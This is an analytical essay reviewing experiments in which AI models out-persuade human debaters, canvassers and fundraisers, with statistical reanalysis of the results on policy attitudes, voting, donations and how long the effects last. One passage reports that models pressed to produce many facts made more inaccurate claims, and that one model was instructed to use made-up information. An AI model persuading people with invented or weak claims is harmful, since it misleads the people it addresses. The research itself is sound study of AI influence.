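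*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) shows a ceiling more clearly. In its US experiment, an AI argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and participants rated their likelihood of voting before and after. Many started at 100%, so their rating could not rise. The table shows how much more likely a candidate's own supporters were to vote if the AI had argued for that candidate instead of the opponent.

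| Supporters of | Started below 100% | Started at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 5.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Trump | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |

Nobody who starts at 100% can become more likely to vote. The small differences in the last column arose because these supporters' ratings fell further, on average, when the AI argued for the other side. In a similar experiment in Canada, the ratings of Mark Carney supporters who started at 100% fell by an average of 1.2 points after they talked to an AI that argued for him.

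Knowledge of the issue made a smaller difference. AI's advantage over the average human persuader was 7.0 points for persuadees at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. This makes sense if the AI persuades largely by supplying facts, since well-informed people will have heard more of them before. But they may also hold firmer views or differ in other ways, so knowledge itself may not be the cause.

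### Turning opponents into supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of persuadees who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the class of persuader. The AI's overall lead was 16.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1).

This is probably much the same result as the lead of about 6 points on the agreement scale, though it sounds more dramatic in these units. A count of conversions records only whether someone crossed the line between opposing and supporting. If the line is at 50, a move from 48 to 52 counts but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't. When many opponents finish near the line, a modest shift moves many of them across it.

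If opponents' final scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, their average must rise by about 8.6 points for the share above 50 to go from 31.5% to 48%. That is almost the same as the AI's 8.7-point advantage with persuadees at the 25th percentile of initial agreement.

The 48% includes some opponents who would have switched sides after a neutral chat, but this doesn't affect the gap between the AI and people. In a referendum, where all that matters is which side a voter ends up on, the AI would win over about 14 more of every 100 opponents than the most successful class of human persuaders.

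### Could there be a specialist?

A debater could be mediocre in general but very persuasive on assisted dying. The results by issue wouldn't show this, because they average her conversations with everyone else's. Her own record wouldn't show it either, because it would include only about two conversations on the subject.

The table divides each person's conversations evenly among the ten issues, and separately among four equal audience groups. The last column again assumes σ is 20.

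| Class | Conversations per person | Per issue | Per quarter of the audience | Chance error for one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Selected laypeople | 11.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| Elite debaters | 18.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Coached debaters | 25.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 51.3 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

Even for a canvasser, the chance error in a result from a quarter of the audience is nearly as large as the AI's lead. Searching for winners among such small samples would produce many false winners. The 56 elite debaters and ten issues make 560 combinations, and 150 to 200 of these would appear to beat the AI even if every debater were equally good on every issue.

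Researchers could still find out whether specialists exist without identifying any of them. They could estimate how much people's skill varies from issue to issue by adding an adjustment for each combination of persuader and issue to Hackenburg and colleagues' model. With two conversations per combination, the estimate would be rough, but it would use everyone's data instead of one person's.

The issue with the narrowest gap is the most promising place to find a person who matches the AI. Suppose the AI's true lead over the average person there is 4 points, and people's overall effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 2 points, which seems plausible for ordinary people. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 44 would match the AI on that issue, compared with 1 in 740 on an issue where the AI leads by 6 points. About six of the 275 laypeople and debaters would then have been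 as good as the AI on the issue with the narrowest gap.

If each person's skill also varied from issue to issue by 2 points, the combined spread would be √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and 1 person in 13 would match the AI on its weakest issue. If the combined spread were only 0.7 points, practically nobody would. A study could therefore find the AI significantly ahead on all ten issues even if several participants matched it on one of them.

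### Matching persuaders to audiences

If some people are more persuasive with certain audiences, a campaign could gain by choosing the right person for each voter. Many campaigners think shared demographics help. Broockman and colleagues surveyed a small group of academics and campaign practitioners, and 80% of them expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. They then analysed eight experiments, with 6,139 observations, and found little support for this.

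In six of the experiments, trained canvassers went door to door to discuss transgender rights, undocumented immigrants or abortion. In the other two, Democrats and Republicans with no training talked on video calls meant to reduce hostility between the parties. Broockman and colleagues excluded conversations by text or phone because they wanted people to have clear signs of who they were talking to.

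The canvassing studies randomly assigned canvassers to voters, and the video studies paired people in the order they arrived. In another form of interaction test, Broockman and colleagues estimated the conversation's effect separately for matched and unmatched pairs in each experiment, then combined the differences across experiments.

In the canvassing studies, conversations had an average effect of about 0.10 standard deviations. When the canvasser and the person they spoke to were the same race, the effect was 0.007 standard deviations larger, with a standard error of 0.028. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that difference is 0.06, which is below the 0.10 or so that Broockman and colleagues calculated matching would have to add to be worth its cost. The results for gender were similar.

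If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.007 standard deviations is about 0.1 points and 0.06 is 1.2 points. Neither would change the AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters much.

The upper limit looks larger in relative terms, because 0.06 is 60% of the canvassers' average effect. If matching made debaters 60% more persuasive, their effect would rise from 8.3 to about 13 points, nearly as high as the AI's. The best estimate is a gain of only 7%, or about 0.6 points for a debater.

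Some kinds of match have barely been tested. Race, gender and age all matched in only 5% of cases, too few to rule out a large benefit. Among voters of colour, the estimated benefit of sharing a race was −0.013 standard deviations, but the chance error was 0.087, so the true benefit could be larger than the average effect of a conversation. All the experiments were American, most of the topics had little to do with the shared characteristic, and Broockman and colleagues did not test whether shared political views help.

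One explanation for the results is that having to reply makes people think hard about an argument, so they pay less attention to who is making it. If so, matching should matter even less in an anonymous text chat, where people can't see who they are talking to.

Studies of AI have found similar results. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, participants reported less human-like trust in the AI presented as foreign, but they conceded to it just as readily and did not argue back more. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their earlier study of written messages, had GPT-4 imitate the language and beliefs of a US political party. These messages were not significantly more or less persuasive than those it wrote without playing a role.

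*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that tailoring an AI's messages to the individual affected their persuasiveness less than the AI's training and instructions did.

In 71% of human conversations in the larger study, persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI's advantage over them was 6.0 points. But persuaders chose their own approach, so if they saved stories and questions for the people who seemed hardest to persuade, those methods may work better than this comparison suggests.

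### Parties and countries

In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, the share of participants intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to an AI that argued for her. The rise did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters, and the 95% interval for the difference was about 2 points either way. Results for the AI arguing for Trump were similar.

The AI may have achieved the same result in different ways with different audiences. Lin and colleagues found that it mostly changed the preferences of the other candidate's supporters, while among a candidate's own supporters it mostly increased the likelihood of voting. A persuader who can't persuade opponents could still help get supporters to vote.

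The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The table shows how many more participants intended to vote for a candidate when the AI argued for that candidate instead of the opponent. The figures for Canada and Poland are from conversations in which the AI followed its standard instructions.

| Country | Candidate | Increase (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
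| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

The difference between the United States and the other two countries is too large to be luck, but the country may not be the reason. The elections took place at different times, the AI's instructions differed, and Americans may have had unusually settled opinions of Trump.

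In Poland, the AI's effect on people's likelihood of voting may have differed by the candidate they supported. Compared with hearing the AI argue for the opponent, hearing it argue for their own candidate made Trzaskowski supporters 4.4 points more likely to vote and Nawrocki supporters 2.0 points less likely. Only the increase was statistically significant. Lin and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, but a rough interaction test based on their confidence intervals gives a difference of 6.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.017.

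The Polish difference would be significant if it were the only one tested. But the same comparison is possible in all three countries, and the two sides hardly differed in the United States or Canada. With three tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off for the smallest p-value is about 0.017, roughly equal to the Polish p-value, so the Polish result is borderline.

Lin and colleagues did not test human persuaders, so their results can't show whether AI's advantage over humans varies by country. Hackenburg and colleagues did test them, but only on UK policies. Canadian and Polish voters may have been easier for anyone to persuade. If so, local canvassers would also do better there, and might be no further behind the AI than canvassers in Britain.

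## Coaching the people and slowing the AI

In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues used the AI that had beaten elite debaters to coach them, and separately limited how much and how fast the AI could write. The coached debaters still trailed the unconstrained AI by 4.1 points, but they tied with the constrained one. The limits probably worked mainly by reducing the number of facts the AI could fit into a conversation, although the experiment can't separate this from the other effects of short, slow messages.

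### Eight hours with the AI that won

There was some reason to expect coaching to work. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which people got better at board games after exposure to an AI that played better than the best humans. But the benefit may be narrow. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater, cites an account in which Go players improved mainly by memorising the AI's moves, and their play after about move 60 did not improve.

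Of the 56 elite debaters, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their Study 1 conversations, each marked with how much the persuadee had changed their view, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They then argued for the same policies again, under the same incentives.

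They did write longer messages, by about 10 words (19%), and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation (54%). A checkable claim is one that someone could show to be true or false, such as a figure for the annual cost of the monarchy. These numbers imply a rise from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI.

The debaters became 1.0 point more persuasive (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), a gain that could easily be due to chance. Their effect of 9.7 points was still the highest of any human class. Their gap with the AI narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points. About half of that came from the debaters' gain, and the rest apparently came from the AI doing slightly worse in Study 2 than in Study 1.

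With an interval this wide, the study could reliably detect only a gain of about 2 points or more, so coaching may well have helped a little. But even a gain of 2.5 points would have left the debaters far behind the AI.

It's also unclear how much of any gain came from the coaching, because all 43 returning debaters used the tool. A comparison group that returned without coaching would have shown how much debaters improve through practice alone. The 13 who did not return may have been less keen or less persuasive than those who did.

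The feedback may not have been very useful. If persuadees' scores scatter by about 20 points for reasons unrelated to the debater (the value of σ assumed throughout), a conversation marked "+25" was probably a decent conversation with a persuadee who happened to move a lot. A debater with 18 marked transcripts could easily have copied what they did in the conversations where they got lucky. The AI's suggested replies were probably a better guide, but a person who had learned to argue exactly like the AI would still have been limited by having to type each reply.

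### Making the AI write like a debater

In the other half of Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the reply length and speed of the elite debaters in Study 1. Its targets averaged 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, compared with 294 words and under a second without limits.

The software delayed each AI reply by a time drawn at random from a bell curve with its extremes cut off, so the pauses varied.

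Length was harder to control, because models told to write about 51 words tended to write too many or too few. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on how much it had written so far:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the planned sample they had already collected, and M is the model's average length up to that point. The formula gives the length the remaining messages must have for the final average to equal E.

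Suppose E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. Its new target is:

(51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words

The model overshoots again and averages 49 words over the next 30% of the study. Its running average is now about 55.3, and the formula lowers the target to 41. If it overshoots by another 4 words and writes 45 for the rest of the study, it finishes with an average of about 52, which is within about a word of the debaters' average even though it missed every target.

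This only works if the researchers correct the model early enough. A model that still averaged 57 words after 90% of the sample would get a target of −3 words.

The formula also matches only the average message length, so a constrained model could write 20 words in one message and 90 in another, which might suit some conversations better than a steady 51.

### The tie

The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters could have been up to 1.7 points better than the constrained AI or up to 1.6 points worse. The interval rules out a lead close to the 4.1 points that the AI had without limits.

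The limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, with an interval of 2.8 to 5.5. This is the most reliable result in Study 2, because the software randomly assigned persuadees to the AI with or without the limits.

Coaching may have contributed little to the tie that Hackenburg and colleagues say experts achieved "after coaching". If it added only 1 point, the debaters would have been about 1 point behind the constrained AI without it, a gap that would have been hard to distinguish from a tie.

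The two sides were not perfectly matched, either. The table lists the reported averages. The words per conversation are rough because they are average message length times average number of turns, and the message length for the unconstrained AI is from Study 1.

| | Coached debaters | Constrained AI | Unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 61 | 51 | 294 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
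| Words per conversation | 290 | 330 | 1,900 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 4.6 | 12 | 37 |
| Words per claim | 63 | 27 | 52 |
| Persuasive effect | 9.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

The coached debaters wrote longer messages than the constrained AI, because the researchers had set the AI's limits before coaching made the debaters wordier. But the AI's conversations lasted nearly two turns longer, so it probably wrote slightly more overall. It isn't clear why persuadees stayed longer with an AI that took as long to reply as a person would.

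Longer conversations can't explain why the unconstrained AI wins, because the constrained AI had almost as many turns and still lost its whole lead. The similar turn counts also suggest that the AI wrote less because each message was shorter, not because the delay gave it fewer chances to write.

### Was it the facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it delivers more information. The idea comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK talked about politics with one of 19 AI models. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

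The instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The researchers predicted that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders, since no person can produce as much information as quickly.

The results of Study 2 fit this account well. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Afterwards, persuadees rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. They also rated it 7.5 points more human, but that evidently did not make up for these losses.

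However, these ratings are not independent evidence about the cause, because people who have just changed their minds have good reason to say the arguments were strong. If the limits made the AI less persuasive in some other way, people might still have rated its arguments lower.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect for each human class and version of the AI in Studies 1 and 2. An automated system extracted the claims from every message and searched the web to check them. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 should matter as much as going from 20 to 40.

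An R² of 0.89 is very high, but it describes a fairly small number of averages, so it does not mean that counting the claims in a single conversation would tell you how far the persuadee moved. The fit was equally good among the human classes alone, but the two studies had only four of those. If the number of claims and persuasion were unrelated, four averages would still produce an R² that high about 6% of the time. In the 2025 study, which had many more conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation, or 75% among models that had been through their developers' own post-training.

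Elite debaters made more claims than random laypeople, but they also had more experience, more preparation and better pay. Any of these could have made them more persuasive.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* overstates the evidence when it says the researchers managed to "pin down" the factors behind the AI's success. Random assignment shows that short and slow messages together made the AI less persuasive, but nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The 2025 study came closer by randomising the models' instructions, which changed how many claims they made, but an instruction to tell stories also changes much else about a conversation.

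The tie is hard to explain with the theory. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims, so on the same scale they should have been about 3.6 points behind the constrained AI, but they were level with it.

The limits may have hurt the AI in ways unrelated to the number of facts it gave. It may have had to drop the explanations that made its facts convincing, or bored people by making them wait. Another possibility is that debaters persuade more with each fact, perhaps by choosing the right one or tying it more closely to what the other person has just said.

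Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people and AI differ in persuasiveness after accounting for the number of claims they make. People were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the constrained AI was excluded, and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second came close (p = 0.07), which hints that a good human persuader can persuade more with each claim than AI can.

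A 2019 debate also suggests this. Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, argued against preschool subsidies in a public contest with IBM's Project Debater. According to *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, he used fewer facts but framed them more convincingly. Support for his side rose from 13% to 30% of the audience, while support for the AI's side fell from 79% to 62%, although far more people said the AI had given them the more enriching content. This was only one debate against an old system, and a side that starts with 79% has more support to lose.

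### True and false claims

If the AI wins by supplying more information, it matters whether that information is true. False claims may work about as well as true ones, since people can't easily check either during a 14-minute chat. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

The 2025 study has some weak evidence that inventing facts doesn't help. The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to show much about how persuasive false claims are.

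The study found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When told to focus on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests this may happen because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

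A debater who uses only facts they are sure of will run out much sooner than a model that also makes less certain claims. If making more factual claims is more persuasive, some of the AI's lead over people may come from claims that a careful person would refuse to make.

### Separating length, speed and facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of length from the effect of facts, although it studied conspiracy theories instead of policies. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it. With its standard instructions, the AI reduced people's belief by 10.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

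Other participants talked with a version of the AI told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote about half as many words per conversation (588 instead of 1,226) but made two-thirds as many factual claims. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer messages. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers' 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.5 points less effective than the standard version to 6.9 points more effective, so halving the length is unlikely to have made the AI much less persuasive.

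Making the AI argue without evidence or reasoned argument reduced its persuasiveness much more, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

This is good evidence that facts matter more than length, at least for conspiracy theories. But the version without facts also told many more stories, so the lack of facts was not the only difference. The brief version still averaged nearly 200 words per message, about four times the limit in Study 2. Evidence may also bear more directly on whether a conspiracy happened than on whether the UK should keep its monarchy.

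Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The debaters had 16 hours of paid preparation and probably knew enough facts about the state pension age. It may be harder to find the right fact during a conversation and type it out before the other person loses interest.

To find out which limit matters, researchers could randomly assign the AI's length, speed and number of claims separately. They can't test every combination, because 37 claims won't fit into six messages of 51 words. But these four versions are feasible:

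| Message length | Claims per conversation | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 or 5 | Whether an AI with as few facts as a coached debater is less persuasive than one |
| Short | 12 | The effect of more facts at the same length |
| Long | 12 | The effect of length with the same number of facts |
| Long | 37 | The effect of more facts in long messages |

Half of the persuadees in each row would get instant replies and the other half would wait about 92 seconds, to measure the effect of speed. With 500 conversations in each of the eight groups and σ at 20, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference between two rows, or a 1.8-point effect of the delay. It would take 4,000 conversations, about a fifth as many as Hackenburg and colleagues ran, and no human persuaders.

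If the number of facts explained nearly all of the AI's advantage, people could try to match it with prepared, well-organised evidence. If length or speed mattered in its own right, they would need help with typing instead.

### Does a tie under limits count?

People who agree about the results of Study 2 still disagree about what they mean. Jack Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 462*, qualifies the tie by saying that it required "artificial constraints" on the AI. Linch goes further, saying the researchers added boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides matched. That description is a little unfair, since Hackenburg and colleagues based the limits on the debaters' own pace in Study 1 and did not adjust them to produce a tie.

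*Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, by a former debater, argues that whether humans can match AI depends on what you consider a fair comparison. The AI wins when both sides have equal time, but not when they have equal speed and message length.

The case for counting the tie is that it compares how well each side argues rather than how fast it writes. When both sides had to write at about the same pace, people who had trained for years did as well as the AI, even though it made more than twice as many claims. The AI's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from a special ability to find the words that will change someone's mind.

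But an AI's speed is more a part of its skill than a printer's is. To write 294 relevant words in under a second, it also has to select the facts and build the argument in that time. Competitive debating rewards speed too, because both sides get the same number of minutes and someone who can fit more good arguments into them has an advantage. The former debater recalls that in 2021 and 2022 it was fashionable to speak very quickly and pile up arguments that were hard to follow. By the standards of their own sport, the debaters lost to an opponent who used the time better.

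The constrained AI may also have been weaker than it needed to be. It led with information, a strategy that had proved best when models could write as much as they liked, but a different one might work better in 51 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore may not have measured how well an AI designed for strict limits could perform.

The tie is therefore evidence that people can match AI's skill at arguing, but not that they can match AI in normal use. The limits would matter outside an experiment only if something else imposed them, such as a messaging platform that restricts how much automated accounts can write.

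On such a platform, people who match the AI would no longer be hard to find. Coached debaters were as persuasive as the constrained AI on average, so if their true effects are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would be at least as persuasive as the AI. If the spread between persuaders (τ) is 2.15 points, about 1 in 4 uncoached debaters and 1 in 8 selected laypeople would also match it. If the spread is only 0.7 points, about 1 in 44 uncoached debaters and practically no laypeople would. The highest individual estimate in Studies 1 and 2 was 9.9 points, well below the unconstrained AI's effect but slightly above the constrained AI's.

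## Donations, lasting effects and life outside the experiment

In Study 4, Hackenburg and colleagues also had AI compete with professional fundraisers for real donations to Save the Children, and the AI's conversations increased giving about three times as much as the fundraisers' did. But months later, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had worn off and its effect on donations was undetectable. Campaigns that used AI in the 2026 US midterms have also seen little benefit from it. These findings affect how much it matters whether people can match AI in conversation, but they don't show that people can.

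### A pound for Save the Children

The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity to suit the human persuaders. AppcoUK, which supplied the canvassers for Study 3, had collected for it from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors. Eighteen of its canvassers took part, for the same hourly pay as before. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier studies, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After about ten minutes of chat, persuadees decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

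People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus, or 6.6 pence, than people who had a neutral chat (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6). People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the neutral group (16.6 to 26.0). The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is fairly precise (11.3 to 18.1). The ratio of "more than 3x" in the article's abstract is much less precise, because the canvassers' effect might have been very small. Based on a rough calculation from the intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 11.

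Probably none of the 18 canvassers could have matched the AI. The widths of the intervals suggest that the spread between canvassers (τ) was about 2.6 pence. If their abilities follow a bell curve, the AI was more than five standard deviations above the average canvasser, and practically no canvasser of this kind would match it. An estimate from 18 people is uncertain, but even with a spread of 5 pence, only about 1 canvasser in 600 would be as good as the AI. This is stronger evidence than the attitude studies provide that the average doesn't hide an exceptional person who can match the AI, although it covers fundraisers from only one firm.

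The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more each. The table shows how these two gains combine. The canvassers' figures are invented, but the gaps between the rows are real.

| Persuader | Share who give | Average gift | Raised per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvasser | 80% | 60p | 48.0p |
| AI | 86% | 72.9p | 62.7p |

The AI would have raised 3.6 pence more per person than the canvassers if it had only persuaded more people to give, and 10.3 pence more if it had only obtained larger gifts. Larger gifts account for most of its lead in this example, partly because few people are left to win over when 80% already give. The reported gaps are consistent only if about two-thirds or more of the people the canvassers tried to persuade gave, which makes them a much friendlier audience than passers-by on a street.

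The figure for larger gifts also compares slightly different groups of people, since it leaves out everyone who gave nothing. The extra donors the AI persuaded may have been reluctant and given only a few pence. If so, they lowered the AI's average gift, and its effect on people who would have given anyway was larger than 12.9 pence.

### How much a pound can show

Linch objects that these donations were fractions of a pound and may reveal little about real giving. This criticism of the headline seems right to me, and the researchers also describe the stakes as low.

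AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36.50 each. People have more reason to hesitate over £36.50 of their own money than over £1 they have just received, and overcoming that hesitation may be much of a canvasser's skill. The £1 limit also hides big successes, because a canvasser who could have persuaded someone to give £50 gets credit for £1 at most.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI asked people to donate part of a bonus to campaigning organisations. Across all bonus sizes, people gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus than after a neutral chat. When the bonus was £2 to £4, they gave 12 pence more, or 3 to 6% of it. The AI's effect therefore doesn't seem to fall sharply as the sum grows, at least up to £4, but the study had no human persuaders.

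The same study gives a reason not to judge fundraisers by how well they change attitudes. How much a version of the AI changed attitudes was at most weakly correlated with how many people it persuaded to sign a petition (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue worked well for attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for petitions, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The study compared versions of an AI, but if the same is true of people, a search for exceptional persuaders would have to test attitudes and donations separately.

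It is also unclear why the AI raised so much more than the canvassers. The people asked to give rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven things the researchers thought might drive giving, including several it had no instructions to use, and found it more empathetic. But people who have just given money may think well of whoever asked for it, so these ratings may not explain why they gave.

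### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees back. Of those in Studies 1 to 3, 2,782 rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table covers only the conversations of people who returned.

| | Right after the conversation | At follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
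| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's advantage | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI had lost about 85% of its effect, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This doesn't establish that human persuasion fades faster. If both had kept 15% of their effect, the humans would have had 1.1 points left and the AI would have led by 0.8 points, and both figures are within the intervals.

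Whether a campaign uses people or AI therefore matters less when the decision is months away. A canvasser who talks to someone the day before a vote will probably influence their vote more than an AI that talked to them the previous winter. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but the researchers have not tested this.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they did not publicly commit to a plan for it in advance. This left them freer to choose a flattering analysis, although they limited that freedom by reusing the statistical models from the main studies. About three in ten persuadees did not return. The return rate was similar for AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers accounted for the missing people.

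Persuadees from Study 4 received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated this time. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at least two-thirds of its original lead had probably disappeared.

### Where people might do better

People may have their best chance of matching AI in spoken conversation, because speech would remove much of the AI's advantage in speed. Elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people talk at around 150. Someone who spoke for half of a 14-minute conversation could say about 1,000 words, over three times as many as the coached debaters wrote. The AI would still have more facts to draw on, but it would have to present them much more slowly for a listener to follow, since a 294-word reply takes about two minutes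 to say aloud.

People may also build more rapport in person, but the evidence that this makes them much more persuasive is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study that found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text, and another that found skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. However, the first study did not test conversation, and the second compared people only with other people. Since AI can also speak, the relevant test would compare people with AI in spoken conversation.

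Existing relationships are harder for an AI to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on friends who texted each other before the 2018 US midterms as a sign that messages from people you know can be unusually effective. That research was about getting friends to vote, which is probably easier than changing their minds. And even if you could persuade your sister as well as an AI could, you couldn't do the same with most voters, because you don't know them.

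The case that salespeople, negotiators or politicians could match AI is mostly speculation. Salespeople often choose whom to spend time on, and negotiators can offer something in return, but the experiments allowed neither. However, the canvassers also had long experience, and they still didn't come close to the AI.

All the persuadees had volunteered, many of them repeatedly. The AI also led in their first session, so its lead doesn't depend on repeat participants who have got used to the task. But no session included people who avoid such studies. A canvasser on the doorstep may be able to start a conversation with someone who would ignore a text.

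Some people might refuse to listen to a machine. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found no such resistance among people who read labelled messages. We can't infer from this how many people would choose to read them.

### Looking for AI's influence in elections

If AI is this persuasive, its influence should arguably be visible by now. Linch and Simon doubt that AI has comparable influence outside the experiments. Tadepalli makes the most detailed case for this, much of it based on the 2026 midterms. His conclusion may well be right, but some of his evidence is weaker than it first appears.

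He says that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and then lost badly. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the same total but reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, which isn't necessarily 90% of the money. More importantly, an ad can't respond to the person watching it. In the large 2025 experiment that Simon describes, conversations with AI were 41 to 52% more persuasive than static messages. The failure of AI-generated ads is therefore only weak evidence about AI conversations.

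Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had worked, Republicans would have beaten their polls, when in fact the polls underestimated Democrats. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, found errors of more than nine points in some races, but according to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, pollsters mostly misjudged who would turn out. Late national polls had Democrats about 9 points ahead, but they were on course to win by about 14.

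An error that large could easily hide a small effect of AI persuasion. Persuasion also needn't cause any polling error, because a voter whom an AI had won over in September would have told pollsters their new preference in October.

The evidence from text messages is more relevant because these were conversations. In the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, which Tadepalli takes from CBS News, 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. A partner at another firm, Vector Political, told Javaid that its reply rate was 5 to 10% and that 10 to 20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts, which could take much less than an hour. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

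Wisconsin Public Radio reports a similar result from a state Supreme Court election, in which a group used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters and just over 10,000 responded. Even if the AI had changed the vote of one in five of them, it would have gained only about 2,000 votes.

A low reply rate matters as much as a weak argument, since the average effect on everyone contacted is:

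average effect = share who reply × persuasive effect

With a reply rate of 1.7%, an AI that moves the people who reply by 12.9 points has an average effect of about 0.22 points on everyone it texts. Canvassers who move people 6.9 points could match that average effect with a reply rate of 3.2%, nearly twice as high. For every 100,000 voters contacted, they would need about 740 hours of 14-minute conversations. None of these reports compares AI's reply rate with that of human texters, so it is unknown whether people would get enough extra replies to match AI.

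Tadepalli's other main example is foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models for propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. These operations were mostly trying to find an audience, which is a different problem from persuading someone who is already listening.

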